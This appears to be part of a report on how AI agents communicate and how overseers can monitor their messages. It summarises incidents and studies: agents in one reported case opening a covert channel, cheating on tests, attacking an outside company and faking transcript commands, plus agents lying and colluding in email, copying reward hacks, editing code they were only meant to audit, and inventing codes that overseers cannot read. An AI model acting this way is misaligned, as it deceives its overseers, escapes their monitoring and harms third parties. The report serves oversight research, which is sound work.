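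### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

A model can reason outside the format. Lee and colleagues let the open-weight models answer in plain text and then convert the answer in a second call. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over answering directly in the format, with significant gains in 42 of 72 comparisons and losses in 2. Letting the models write private reasoning before a formatted answer raised accuracy by 9.2 points but was less dependable, with 43 comparisons better and 11 worse. On writing tasks, the second call helped partly, and private reasoning did not help.

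The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids that call by letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, after which software enforces the format in the same response. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that this added fewer than 15 tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and, like earlier researchers, found that the models often did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely before answering. Qwen3-8B, however, did better with JSON on the last-letter puzzle. When the prompt and expected format stayed the same, enforcing that format either maintained or improved accuracy. The gains were largest, up to 17.4%, when the schema also ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters.

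They also give a proof of why enforcement should not hurt. At each step, software removes the tokens that would break the format and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Let *Zₜ* be the probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens at step *t*. If the correct answer *Y\** has *T* tokens, its probability under enforcement is

P_enforced(*Y\**) = P(*Y\**) / (*Z₁* × *Z₂* × … × *Z_T*)

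Each *Zₜ* is at most 1, so the division cannot make the correct answer less likely. For example, the model might assign the invoice's priority field probabilities of 70% for "normal", 20% for "high" and 10% for "asap", where each value is one token. If the schema forbids "asap", the probability of "normal" rises to 78%.

The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer. If the correct response to the changed bank details is "wait until someone has phoned the supplier", and no combination of fields can express it, enforcement reduces its probability to zero and redistributes it among wrong answers. The proof also holds the model's earlier reasoning fixed, so it cannot rule out that asking for JSON makes that reasoning worse. Testing this requires experiments like those of Lee and colleagues.

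Agents commonly reason in text before they call a tool, which is close to the arrangement that recovers most of the reasoning performance lost to formatting. The purchasing agent can compare the order, the delivery and the invoice in prose and then fill in six fields. With a capable model, the claim that formats harm reasoning is therefore a weak objection to typed messages. Unforeseen content is still a problem, because the agent may work out that the new bank details are suspicious but have no field in which to report it.

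### Typed documents against dialogue

The best-known comparison between structured messages and conversation comes from two 2023 systems that simulate a software company. In *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), each agent produces a prescribed document. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into file lists and interface definitions, and engineers write code from those. *MetaGPT* compares unconstrained prose to the game of Chinese whispers, in which a message changes as players pass it on. In *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), agents instead talk in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other responding until they agree.

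Each team tested its own system against the other's, and each won:

| Measure | Tested by | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How well the program runs, from 1 to 4 | Hong and colleagues | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Human corrections per project | Hong and colleagues | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| Tokens per project | Hong and colleagues | 31,255 | 19,292 |
| Programs that run | Qian and colleagues | 41% | 88% |
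| Programs without placeholder code | Qian and colleagues | 48% | 56% |
| Preferred by human judges | Qian and colleagues | 8% | 88% |

Hong and colleagues used only seven tasks for this comparison, while Qian and colleagues drew on a set of 1,200. MetaGPT used more tokens in total but wrote about three times as much code, so it needed half as many tokens per line. It also set records at the time on two sets of short programming problems, solving 85.9% and 87.7%. Those scores don't isolate the effect of typed documents either, because MetaGPT also ran its code and corrected the errors, which added 4.2 and 5.4 points.

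Neither comparison changed only the form of the messages. In a separate test of MetaGPT on two tasks, going from a lone engineer to four roles raised the running score from 1 to 4, so division of labour alone can make a large difference. ChatDev instructed its agents to ask for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, before answering. This may have helped more than prose did, and a typed protocol could include such questions too. The systems also overlap, since ChatDev's conversations follow a fixed sequence and MetaGPT's documents contain prose. The results show that a well-organised team of either kind could beat a rival on its designers' own test in 2023, but not which form of message is better.

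### Formats that models choose

An experiment in *Beyond Natural Language* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the format. The researchers added an instruction that encouraged models to pick a suitable format other than prose, a method they call AutoForm. To test it on communication, they split source texts between two agents, which had to exchange information to answer a question. The average exchange shrank most when GPT-4 opened the conversation and GPT-3.5 replied, falling 72.7% from 345.5 tokens to 94.3, and the answers improved slightly. In the other main tests, exchanges shrank by 9.4% to 41.1%, with answers about as good as before or a little better.

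The same instruction improved single models' reasoning by an average of 3.3 to 5.7 points. The models used lists, tables and logical expressions. When agents wrote to each other, they chose formats that resembled KQML, an agent communication language from the 1990s, although nobody had told them to imitate it.

AutoForm is stronger evidence against wordy prose than for schemas. No software enforced the chosen format, so an agent could have added a sentence about bank details whenever it needed to. The models also chose a format to suit the task, whereas a schema's designer chooses in advance. A poor choice can greatly reduce accuracy. In a preliminary test, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 66.8 points between an ordered list and a multi-level list.

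Later work also suggests that structure saves tokens, but it has similar limits. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes a good part of the redundancy in agents' messages to the rhetoric and syntax of ordinary prose. *CodeAgents* (2025) rewrote prompts and plans in a code-like notation and tested them on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose by 10.7% and input tokens fell by 67.8%. The prose version was a framework's untuned default template, so some of the gain may come from better organisation rather than the notation.

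Structure does not always save tokens, because field names, quotation marks and brackets use tokens too. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compared plain-language tool requests with structured ones on 14 models, and plain language used 25.2% fewer tokens. The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the model, as in the reasoning experiments. GPT-5 did about equally well both ways, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 33.7 points better with structure. Two weaker models scored zero with structure, mostly because they wrote invalid JSON, which enforcing the format would have prevented. Invented symbols and latent messages can save more than either form of text, but they are harder to read.

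### Failures that trace to communication

A better message format can prevent only the failures that come from communication. Cemri and colleagues labelled 1,642 records of agent teams in seven frameworks. Between 41% and 86.7% of tasks failed, depending on the system. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. The largest group, at 44.2%, is faults in the system's design, such as agents that disobey the task description.

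A second group, "inter-agent misalignment", makes up 32.3%, according to *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy and appears to repeat its published figures. Most of this group has little to do with messages, so better messages are unlikely to remove it. It includes agents that drift from the task (7.4%) and agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning (13.2%). The types that directly concern what passes between agents total 9.5%: failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.8%).

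Typed messages would help with only some of these. In the login example, a required field for the user name's format would have exposed the problem, if a designer had thought to include one. A protocol can make the receiver reject a request with missing details, but no field can make an agent ask a question it has not thought of. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents track what others know, notes that agents often fail to combine their information even when they exchange messages successfully.

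The shares may also differ for agents from different companies. The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied share a workspace and a coordinator, so an agent can often find what another failed to mention. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the taxonomy to agents that work for different parties and hold private information, and lists failures that cannot arise without that separation. If the purchasing agent and the payments agent belonged to different companies, the payments agent might have no way to learn about the changed bank details unless the purchasing agent mentioned them.

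### Whether human language suits agents

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) object to text of any kind. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, they argue that agents should not depend on a medium that evolved for people. To send a message, a language model has to turn its internal state, a vector *h*, into text, *l* = *f*(*h*). Many states lead to the same text, so the receiver can only form an estimate, *ĥ*, of the original state. They measure the loss as the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, add it up over every exchange, and conclude that the total cannot fall to zero.

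Liu lists information that is lost when a model picks a word, including the alternatives, their relative probabilities and the model's uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues propose training new models to work in groups. Each model would have a lasting role, and the models would exchange plans and states directly as structured sets of numbers.

The paper is a position paper with no experiments, and its mathematics does not fully support its conclusion. The mathematics shows that the receiver cannot recover the sender's whole state, but the payments agent needs only the invoice number, the amount and the warning about the bank details, and a sentence can carry all of these exactly. Errors also do not have to build up, because agents can copy "4471" through ten messages without changing it, and a receiver in doubt can ask.

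A more serious problem is that a message can leave out the sender's uncertainty. If the purchasing agent is only 60% sure that the delivery matches the order but writes "the delivery matches", the payments agent gets no sign of that doubt. The purchasing agent could have expressed it in prose, and a schema could have required a confidence score, but the agent might not report its doubt accurately in either form.

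Zhou and colleagues also blame natural language when agents report finishing a task they haven't done. But an agent can make the same false report by setting a "status" field to "completed". Six fields hold even less of the sender's state than a paragraph does, so the argument for latent messages over prose also applies to schemas. Zhou and colleagues accept that natural language has "irreplaceable advantages" when people need to inspect and debug a system, and they leave open how developers could keep those advantages once agents exchange vectors.

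## What an overseer can learn from agents' messages

Even Zhou and colleagues, who want agents to stop using human language, grant that people can inspect it. That is the usual argument for letting agents write to each other in prose, and it has three steps:

1. A person can read messages that agents write in natural language.
2. A person who can read the messages can tell what the agents are doing and will do.
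3. Overseers need to be able to tell this, so agents should use natural language.

The second step holds only if the overseer sees every message (*coverage*) and can read it (*legibility*). The messages must also reflect what the agents are really doing (*faithfulness*), and the overseer must be able to pick out the bad ones without too many false alarms (*detection*). Of these conditions, natural language directly provides only legibility.

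Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide the monitoring of a single model's written reasoning in much the same way. They have five conditions because they also require that the reasoning exist, that it be necessary for hard tasks, and that reading it add information beyond what the model's actions show. They do not list coverage separately, though it can be the first condition to fail when monitoring messages between agents.

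### Seeing every message

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to write to one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices for six days, together with a researcher from Redwood Research.

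The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had received tasks that were mistakenly impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, they noticed that they shared a store of software packages and began leaving notes there as folder names. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

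The agents had no approved channel to each other, so an overseer watching only approved channels would have missed all of it. Requiring agents to write clear English or fill in typed fields would have made no difference either. Agents' heavy use of the store had already caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI then switched to a fresh copy of the store, erasing the messages on an earlier board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents were writing to each other again.

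Security engineers call a route like this a covert channel, meaning one that the system's designers did not intend for communication. Any place where one agent can write and another can read might serve as one. In the invoice example, the purchasing agent could leave a remark in the comments of a purchase order that the payments agent later opens. Coverage therefore depends much more on which files and systems the agents share than on the format of their official messages.

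A typed envelope helps with the channels that designers know about. If the harness numbers every message, a gap in the numbers shows that a message is missing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that structured protocols have explicit ways to detect many communication errors, whereas agents that exchange open-ended language each interpret whatever arrives. If a fault cut the last sentence of the purchasing agent's paragraph, where it asked to be consulted about problems, the rest would still be good English, and neither the payments agent nor an overseer would know about the request. By contrast, a typed message that lost its "amount" field would fail the schema check.

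### Reading what the agents wrote

OpenAI later gave METR about 1.2 million entries from the main board, from which the investigators recovered about 63,000 separate messages and nearly 6,000 files. They could decode about three-quarters of the files. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of what the agents wrote to each other through the package store, although some agents also passed files through outside services.

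The messages were in a kind of English. The first one on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", in which an agent asked for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible. Other agents often understood such messages at once, probably because they were copies of the same models doing similar work, but the investigators found them hard to interpret without a lot of context. Agents can drift much further from ordinary language, into private shorthand or latent messages that an overseer can't read at all.

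These agents developed parts of a protocol without being given one. They labelled messages as questions, answers or offers, similar to the performatives of KQML. They set up mailboxes, wrote "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Regular labels make messages easier for software to sort, and METR's text-matching rules assigned about 93% of the board's entries to a category.

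People cannot read traffic on this scale, whatever language it is in. If a company's agents send 100,000 sixty-word messages a day, reading one day's messages at 250 words a minute would take fifty people eight hours. METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, do most of its analysis, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of those they were studying, so one write-up did not spell out that an action was malicious and deceptive.

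In practice, the overseer reading the messages is usually another model, and models read JSON as well as they read prose. Legibility is a good reason to prefer text to latent vectors, but it gives prose no clear advantage over typed messages. Prose can, however, include information the schema has no field for, such as the reason for a payment.

### Whether messages match the facts

A readable message may be false. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents run rival vending-machine businesses for a year and email each other in ordinary language. Across 20 runs with 13 models, the agents sent 2,583 emails, and 12.6% contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. The agents were instructed to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged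 nor forbade deception.

The researchers could check the facts because the simulator kept a structured log. A model first extracted each email's claims about identity, prices, balances, stock and past actions, and ordinary code then compared them with the log. Verifiably false statements were the largest category, well ahead of collusion. An agent's cash balance changes during the day, which made honest statements about it look false, so the researchers left claims about cash balances out of the verdict.

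With typed messages, an overseer does not need a model to find and interpret a claim. If the purchasing agent sets a field called "delivery_checked" to true, a program can compare it directly with the warehouse's records. But the sender can lie in a field as easily as in a sentence, so the comparison needs a record that the sender does not control. A claim with no such record, such as "nothing about this invoice looks odd to me", is no easier to check in typed form.

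An overseer who can read agents' messages can easily spot some misconduct when the messages are in natural language. In one email that the study reproduces, an agent suggested to a competitor in plain English that they charge the same prices for snacks and water, and gave its reasons. The researchers also had another model read the agents' private reasoning, partly to look for deliberate misrepresentation that the emails did not reveal.

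Even a complete record of actions can be wrong. Some of the OpenAI agents worked out how to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. METR found these faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the fakes it found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

### What carries over from written reasoning

Far more research exists on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, than on monitoring messages between agents. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses three kinds of test, in each of which a monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer:

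- In an intervention test, researchers add something that influences the model's response, and the monitor has to detect that influence.
- In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as which theorems it applied.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict some feature of the response.

Researchers could run all of these on messages. For example, they might plant a remark in a supplier's invoice and see whether a monitor can tell from the purchasing agent's request that the remark influenced the agent.

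*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) explains when such monitoring can work at all. With *X* for the prompt, *Z* for the reasoning and *O* for the output, the central quantity is the conditional mutual information

I(*Z*; *O* | *X*)

This measures how much someone who already knows the prompt can learn about the output from the reasoning. If it is zero, reading the reasoning cannot help predict what the model does. The same idea applies to messages if *Z* stands for the message and *O* for what the sender did. If the purchasing agent writes "the warehouse has checked the paper" whether or not it looked at the warehouse's records, an overseer cannot learn from the sentence whether the agent looked. Even when the value is positive, a real monitor may fail to extract information that an ideal one would find.

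Messages differ from reasoning mainly in that they have a reader, and the sender selects what that reader needs, as in a final answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run text through the same layers several times. Monitors given only actions and final answers did much worse than monitors given the reasoning. In several examples from one small model, the reasoning explicitly linked the answer to a hint in the prompt, but the final answer omitted the link even though the prompt had asked for a brief explanation. Messages between agents probably omit similar information, though nobody seems to have measured this in the same way.

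Training may widen the gaps. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise certain content in a model's reasoning, the model may learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, according to METR, and the agents in the July incident worked hard to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. Messages lack this protection because they are part of a model's output, and developers routinely train models to make their output look good to a reader.

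Messages should hold up better than written reasoning in one respect, because a model may stop needing to write its reasoning down. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and said that the model could do many more tasks without any written reasoning. But the payments agent still cannot pay invoice 4471 without receiving the invoice number. As long as agents work separately and the overseer can see all their messages, the substance of each request has to appear in a message, although the sender's motives do not have to.

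An overseer who can read both agents' messages and their written reasoning should keep both. OpenAI has said that its monitor for written reasoning would likely have caught the July activity had it been running. That is plausible because the agents discussed the board freely in their reasoning, and one called it "a covert mailbox among agents".

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the company's agents send 100,000 messages a day, and 10 of them are bad because they request payments that nobody owes. A monitor catches 90% of bad messages and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It finds 9 of the 10, and it also flags 1% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,000. The share of alarms that are real is

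9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If each alarm takes a person five minutes to review, the company needs ten or eleven full-time reviewers, and only about one in 112 of the alarms they check will be real. Catching the one bad message in ten that the monitor misses would hardly change this, because the huge number of good messages produces so many false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good message in 11,000.

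A second monitor could re-examine the alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. But two language models are likely to misjudge the same messages, so the actual result would be worse.

An exact rule on a typed field makes different mistakes from a model. Suppose that 6 of the 10 bad messages name a payee who is not on the approved list or an amount that differs from the invoice on file. A program can reject all 6, and if the company's records are right it rejects no good ones. The other 4 are bad for reasons that only a reader could notice. What happens next depends on whether the rule also reduces the number of messages that the model has to read:

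| Arrangement | Messages the model reads | Bad messages caught, on average | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Exact rule, then model on everything left | 99,994 | 9.6 | 1,000 |
| Exact rule, then model only on messages with open text | 10,000 | 9.6 | 100 |

In the middle row, the rule catches a little more but leaves the reviewers as busy as before. The saving in the last row comes from letting 90,000 messages through unread because they contain only closed fields that match the company's records. This saving is the strongest argument that typed messages make agents easier to monitor, but it holds only if open text fields are rare.

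The result in the last row also depends on all 4 remaining bad messages containing open text. If one of them is among the 90,000, the expected catch falls to 8.7, slightly worse than with the model alone. Such a message could be a request to pay Harlow Paper that has the right payee, invoice and amount but was sent after a fraudster changed the company's bank details. A model that reads only those fields would probably miss it too.

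Real monitors can have alarm rates far below 1%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. A 1% rate would have produced hundreds of thousands of alerts. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. But employees can report only what they notice, so nobody knows how many bad runs the monitor missed.

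### Typed records that software can replay

*VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses typed records in a group of agents that searches for stock-trading signals. VST stands for Verifiable Structured Transport. Two of the agents propose ideas, six evaluate them, and one gives advice. Another model forecasts the advice that the two proposers would receive over the next few rounds, so that the system can try to skip those rounds. The evaluators must never see the forecast, because they might start agreeing with it.

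Each message in VST has three layers. The envelope identifies the message, its sender, its single receiver, its place in the sequence and the schema for its content. The body carries the content. The provenance layer links the message to the log it came from and records whether the message is real or part of a trial, and whether the system accepted the result. The software can then replay a run by rebuilding its history from the log. It doesn't run the agents again, because language models would produce different text the second time.

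For comparison, another version gave the forecasting model the same information as free text. In both versions, 97.5% of the attempted skips passed the system's checks. The free-text version's trading signals did a little better on later market data, and its 100 most promising ones did much better. Each version ran only once, so these differences may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that typing improved the agents' work.

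Typing added one more check, in which software confirmed before every skip that the forecast was addressed only to the two proposers. The paper argues that free text cannot support such a check. That seems too strong, because the check reads the receiver's name in the envelope and would work the same way if the message body were prose, as some of VST's own are. The result is therefore better evidence for typed envelopes than for typed message bodies.

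The system rejected 33 attempted skips, 6 because of the evaluators' warnings and 27 because of measured results on market data. All 33 were well formed, so a schema check alone would have let them through. This may be partly because the forecasting model's training had penalised malformed output.

Li, Liu and Liu have not tested the protection by trying to send a forecast to an evaluator, and they do not claim that the log would reveal tampering. Other systems have ways to check their logs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a harness that stores with each log entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later alteration breaks the chain. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reconstructed the decisions behind 7,500 harmless actions from its log, and every one matched. These methods show that nobody has changed a record since it was written, but they would not expose an entry that was false from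 the start, like the faked commands in the OpenAI transcripts.

### Agents watching other agents

Since people cannot read everything, developers may hope that agents in a team will monitor each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking both a single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

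Teams tended to make worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with two less capable models. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a developer could not have predicted the result on one job from the result on the other.

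Extra communication did not reliably help. Having agents review each other's work brought no consistent improvement, with or without instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did a group chat, though it helped some models on the sepsis task. Much of the trouble was that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Three factors accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task: whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any noticed the harm, and whether any tried to fix it. The link was weaker for the recommender.

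Eight programmers may each report truthfully on their own part, but if none of them tests the finished program, an overseer who relies on their messages won't learn that it misses some patients. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a lead programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and had the authority to change any part of it. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

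A reviewing agent can also interfere with what it reviews. The *Bounded Loops* developers asked two commercial agents to audit their harness's code without changing it. One edited three of the files, and the other noticed only that its line counts no longer matched.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating can spread among agents even when the reviewer does its job. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

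Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the measures used for monitors. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway, perhaps because they had learned a method that worked from the record. Labels still reduced copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when one added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. One exception to the copying was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

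Honest agents could reduce cheating by posting warnings in the team's chat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat, when 82% of agents cheated despite being warned.

These results complicate the base-rate example, which treated the ten bad messages as unrelated. If agents copy what they read, one bad message may lead to hundreds by the end of the day, and a monitor that flags it after delivery has already let other agents see it. Holding messages until they have been checked would avoid this but would delay all 100,000. An exact rule on a typed field takes almost no time, so it can run before delivery. A model that has to read every paragraph is slower, and each of its thousand false alarms would hold up a legitimate request.

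## When agents' messages stop being readable

A monitor that reads every message is useful only while the agents write in a language it can interpret, and a free-text channel does not guarantee that, because the harness delivers any string. OpenAI's agents wrote on their message board in clipped English that METR's investigators found hard to follow. Experiments from 2026 show that agents can move much further from ordinary language, and latent messages contain no words at all.

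### A game about a sick alien

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to study how agents move away from English. In the game, as described in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru is dangerously ill. One agent can observe the patient's sounds and colours but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. The other, a doctor, knows the treatments but depends on the first agent for the symptoms. The Veyru gets worse if they take too long to communicate, so the agents benefit from keeping messages short. They play repeated rounds, and in a "postmortem" stage they can discuss the last round and agree on conventions for the next.

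*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a report on the news site ummid.com, describes agents that began by writing to each other in plain English. Several rounds later, one instruction that had started as a full sentence had shrunk to "@D8fB", and the other agent understood it and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no one to hide them from.

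These languages were compositional, meaning that the sense of a message follows from the sense of its parts, and the agents could build new words from existing pieces. The shorthand "wk51" in the invoice example works in a similar way. An agent that knows it stands for the week of 14 December can write "wk52" for the following week without the agents having to agree on it first.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents invented a new language only when they were under pressure to be efficient, ran on strong models, and had the postmortem. Only the most capable current models invented one, but weaker models could learn an existing language, and new agents picked it up just by seeing it used. Many commercial systems probably meet all three conditions, since developers pay for every token, tend to use the best model they can afford, and often let agents keep notes on how to do better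 next time. Removing these notes might stop a language from starting, but it would not stop one from spreading once an agent had brought it in.

The researchers call the languages incomprehensible to humans because they depart so far from the English that models normally write. "@D8fB" is certainly incomprehensible on its own, but a reader with the full log has more evidence of what it means. If the agents agreed on their conventions in English during a postmortem, the log includes those definitions. A monitoring model could presumably also learn any language that a weaker model can learn by watching. People would then depend on the monitor's translation, but they could test it by having the monitor predict from each message what the receiver will do next.

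Schmidt Sciences points out that a human cannot take over from an agent if they can't understand its earlier exchanges. If the payments agent failed, for example, a clerk would face a queue of strings like "@D8fB" and have no time to learn what they mean.

### Slang in simulated towns

The best-publicised case is less extreme. Emergence, a New York AI company, placed ten agents in simulated towns and ran them on models from several large developers, according to *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Northeastern Global News, 2026). The agents had roles, memories and a currency, and could vote and amend their town's constitution. According to *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), the experiment covered eight models and lasted 16 days, and up to half of the messages in some towns were indecipherable.

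Most examples in the press use ordinary English words. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts that agents wrote "The ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times. It was a warning that the town recorded what everyone did and that others would consult the record. An agent running on an Anthropic model wrote of a "paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Tony Thorne, who directs a slang archive at King's College London, compared the transcripts to *Finnegans Wake*.

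The slang is poor evidence that the agents wanted to keep people out, although the title of Fernández de Lis's article implies that they did. A phrase hides very little if agents repeat it thousands of times and it is clear enough once somebody explains it. The article also reports episodes of deliberate deception, but agents can deceive in plain English, as the vending-machine emails showed.

Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the Northeastern article, reports that towns where agents ran on different models had less slang. Mixing models might therefore slow the drift, but the GlossoGen results suggest that mixing would not stop it, because weaker models there learned what stronger ones had invented.

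Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, provides even weaker evidence. Users registered more than 2.5 million agents, and Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* reports that some of them abandoned English, though it describes the site as much closer to "AI slop" than to science. Users can also tell their agents what to post, so a post proposing a private language may have come from a person.

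Programmers encounter a mild version of this at work. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", a nickname for the dense English of Claude Code and other coding agents, which includes expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". The words come from existing technical fields, and people who spend time with coding agents learn to read them. A Waterloo professor has built a translator for everyone else.

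### Saving words and hiding meaning

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to be brief in some tests and secretive in others. In each round, a sender and a receiver see the same ten pictures in different orders. The sender describes one picture and the receiver has to pick it out, so a random guess is right 10% of the time. An overseer also tries to pick it out, but reads the description as ordinary language. Each result is an average over 300 rounds. The four models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old.

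GPT-4o sometimes invented words without being asked to. When it could use only one word per picture, it made up new ones, such as "blorple" and "Zylo", for 46% of the flags and 64% of the computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. When it could use two words, it almost never did this.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to create a concise language. With descriptions of about ten characters, the receiver identified 89% of the flags, compared with 79% for ordinary English. A receiver that interpreted the new language as English did 10 to 15 percentage points worse on flags and 30 to 40 points worse on the shapes. The researchers had not asked for secrecy in this test, so the language became less readable as a side effect of being brief.

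The covert test did instruct the sender to write messages that the receiver would understand but the overseer would not. Two copies of GPT-4o could communicate even when the receiver never saw the sender's code and had to devise its own from the same pictures. The receiver picked the right flag up to 71% of the time. Pairs of different models did about 30 percentage points worse, which suggests that copies of one model invent similar codes. The best reader of agents' private messages may therefore be another copy of the same model. METR made a similar choice of reader when it analysed the July traffic.

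An overseer may lose the same information whether agents want to save words or hide their meaning, but the remedies differ. If agents shorten their messages to save time, they have no reason to resist when a developer lifts the limit and asks for full sentences. Agents that want to conceal something would look for another way to do it, and they don't need a new language. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) mentions a September report from OpenAI that some models had left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users.

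### Whether these are new languages

Sceptics regard the results as jargon, or as English in code. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) takes much the same view of its own notations. Several models create compact symbols for reasoning, test them on problems and keep the sets that give correct answers with the fewest tokens. The successful sets drop the narrative and keep short marks for elements such as variables, subgoals and checks. Because the models start from human language, mathematical notation and common abbreviations, the paper calls the results "machine-oriented languages" and does not claim that they arose independently of human ones.

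The sceptics are probably right about Emergence's towns, but GlossoGen's languages are harder to dismiss as jargon, because agents could form new words that followed the rules of the old ones. The company with the invoices needs to know whether someone can recover the meaning of "@D8fB" before the money leaves the account, and it makes little difference to the company whether the string belongs to a language or a cipher.

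A private code can also look exactly like ordinary English. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, warns that agents can give familiar words shared meanings of their own. Suppose the purchasing agent starts adding "the warehouse has checked it" only when it wants the payments agent to skip its usual comparison with the order. A monitor searching for strange strings would find nothing, and a person reading the sentence would misunderstand it. Baronchelli advises reading agents' words alongside their actions to find out what the words have come to mean.

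### How a latent message works

To write one word, a model first computes a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers, and converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token and throws the scores away. The receiving model turns that token back into a vector and starts computing again. A latent message skips the word in the middle. For the invoice, the steps might be these:

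1. The purchasing agent's model reads the order, the delivery note and the invoice as usual.
2. The harness copies some of the vectors that the model has computed.
3. If the payments agent runs on a different model, or takes in the vectors at a different layer, software converts them to fit, often with a mapping that developers have trained for the purpose.
4. The software inserts them into the payments agent's model, where they can take the place of words at the input, join the computation at a later layer, or serve as stored context.
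5. The payments agent continues from there and calls the payment tool.

One method in Liu's survey, called CIPHER, sends a blend of word vectors. If the purchasing agent is 60% sure that the delivery matches the order, it could in effect send

0.6 × *e*("matches") + 0.4 × *e*("differs")

where *e* is the vector that represents a word at the model's input. The blend preserves the doubt, which disappears when the agent has to write one word or the other.

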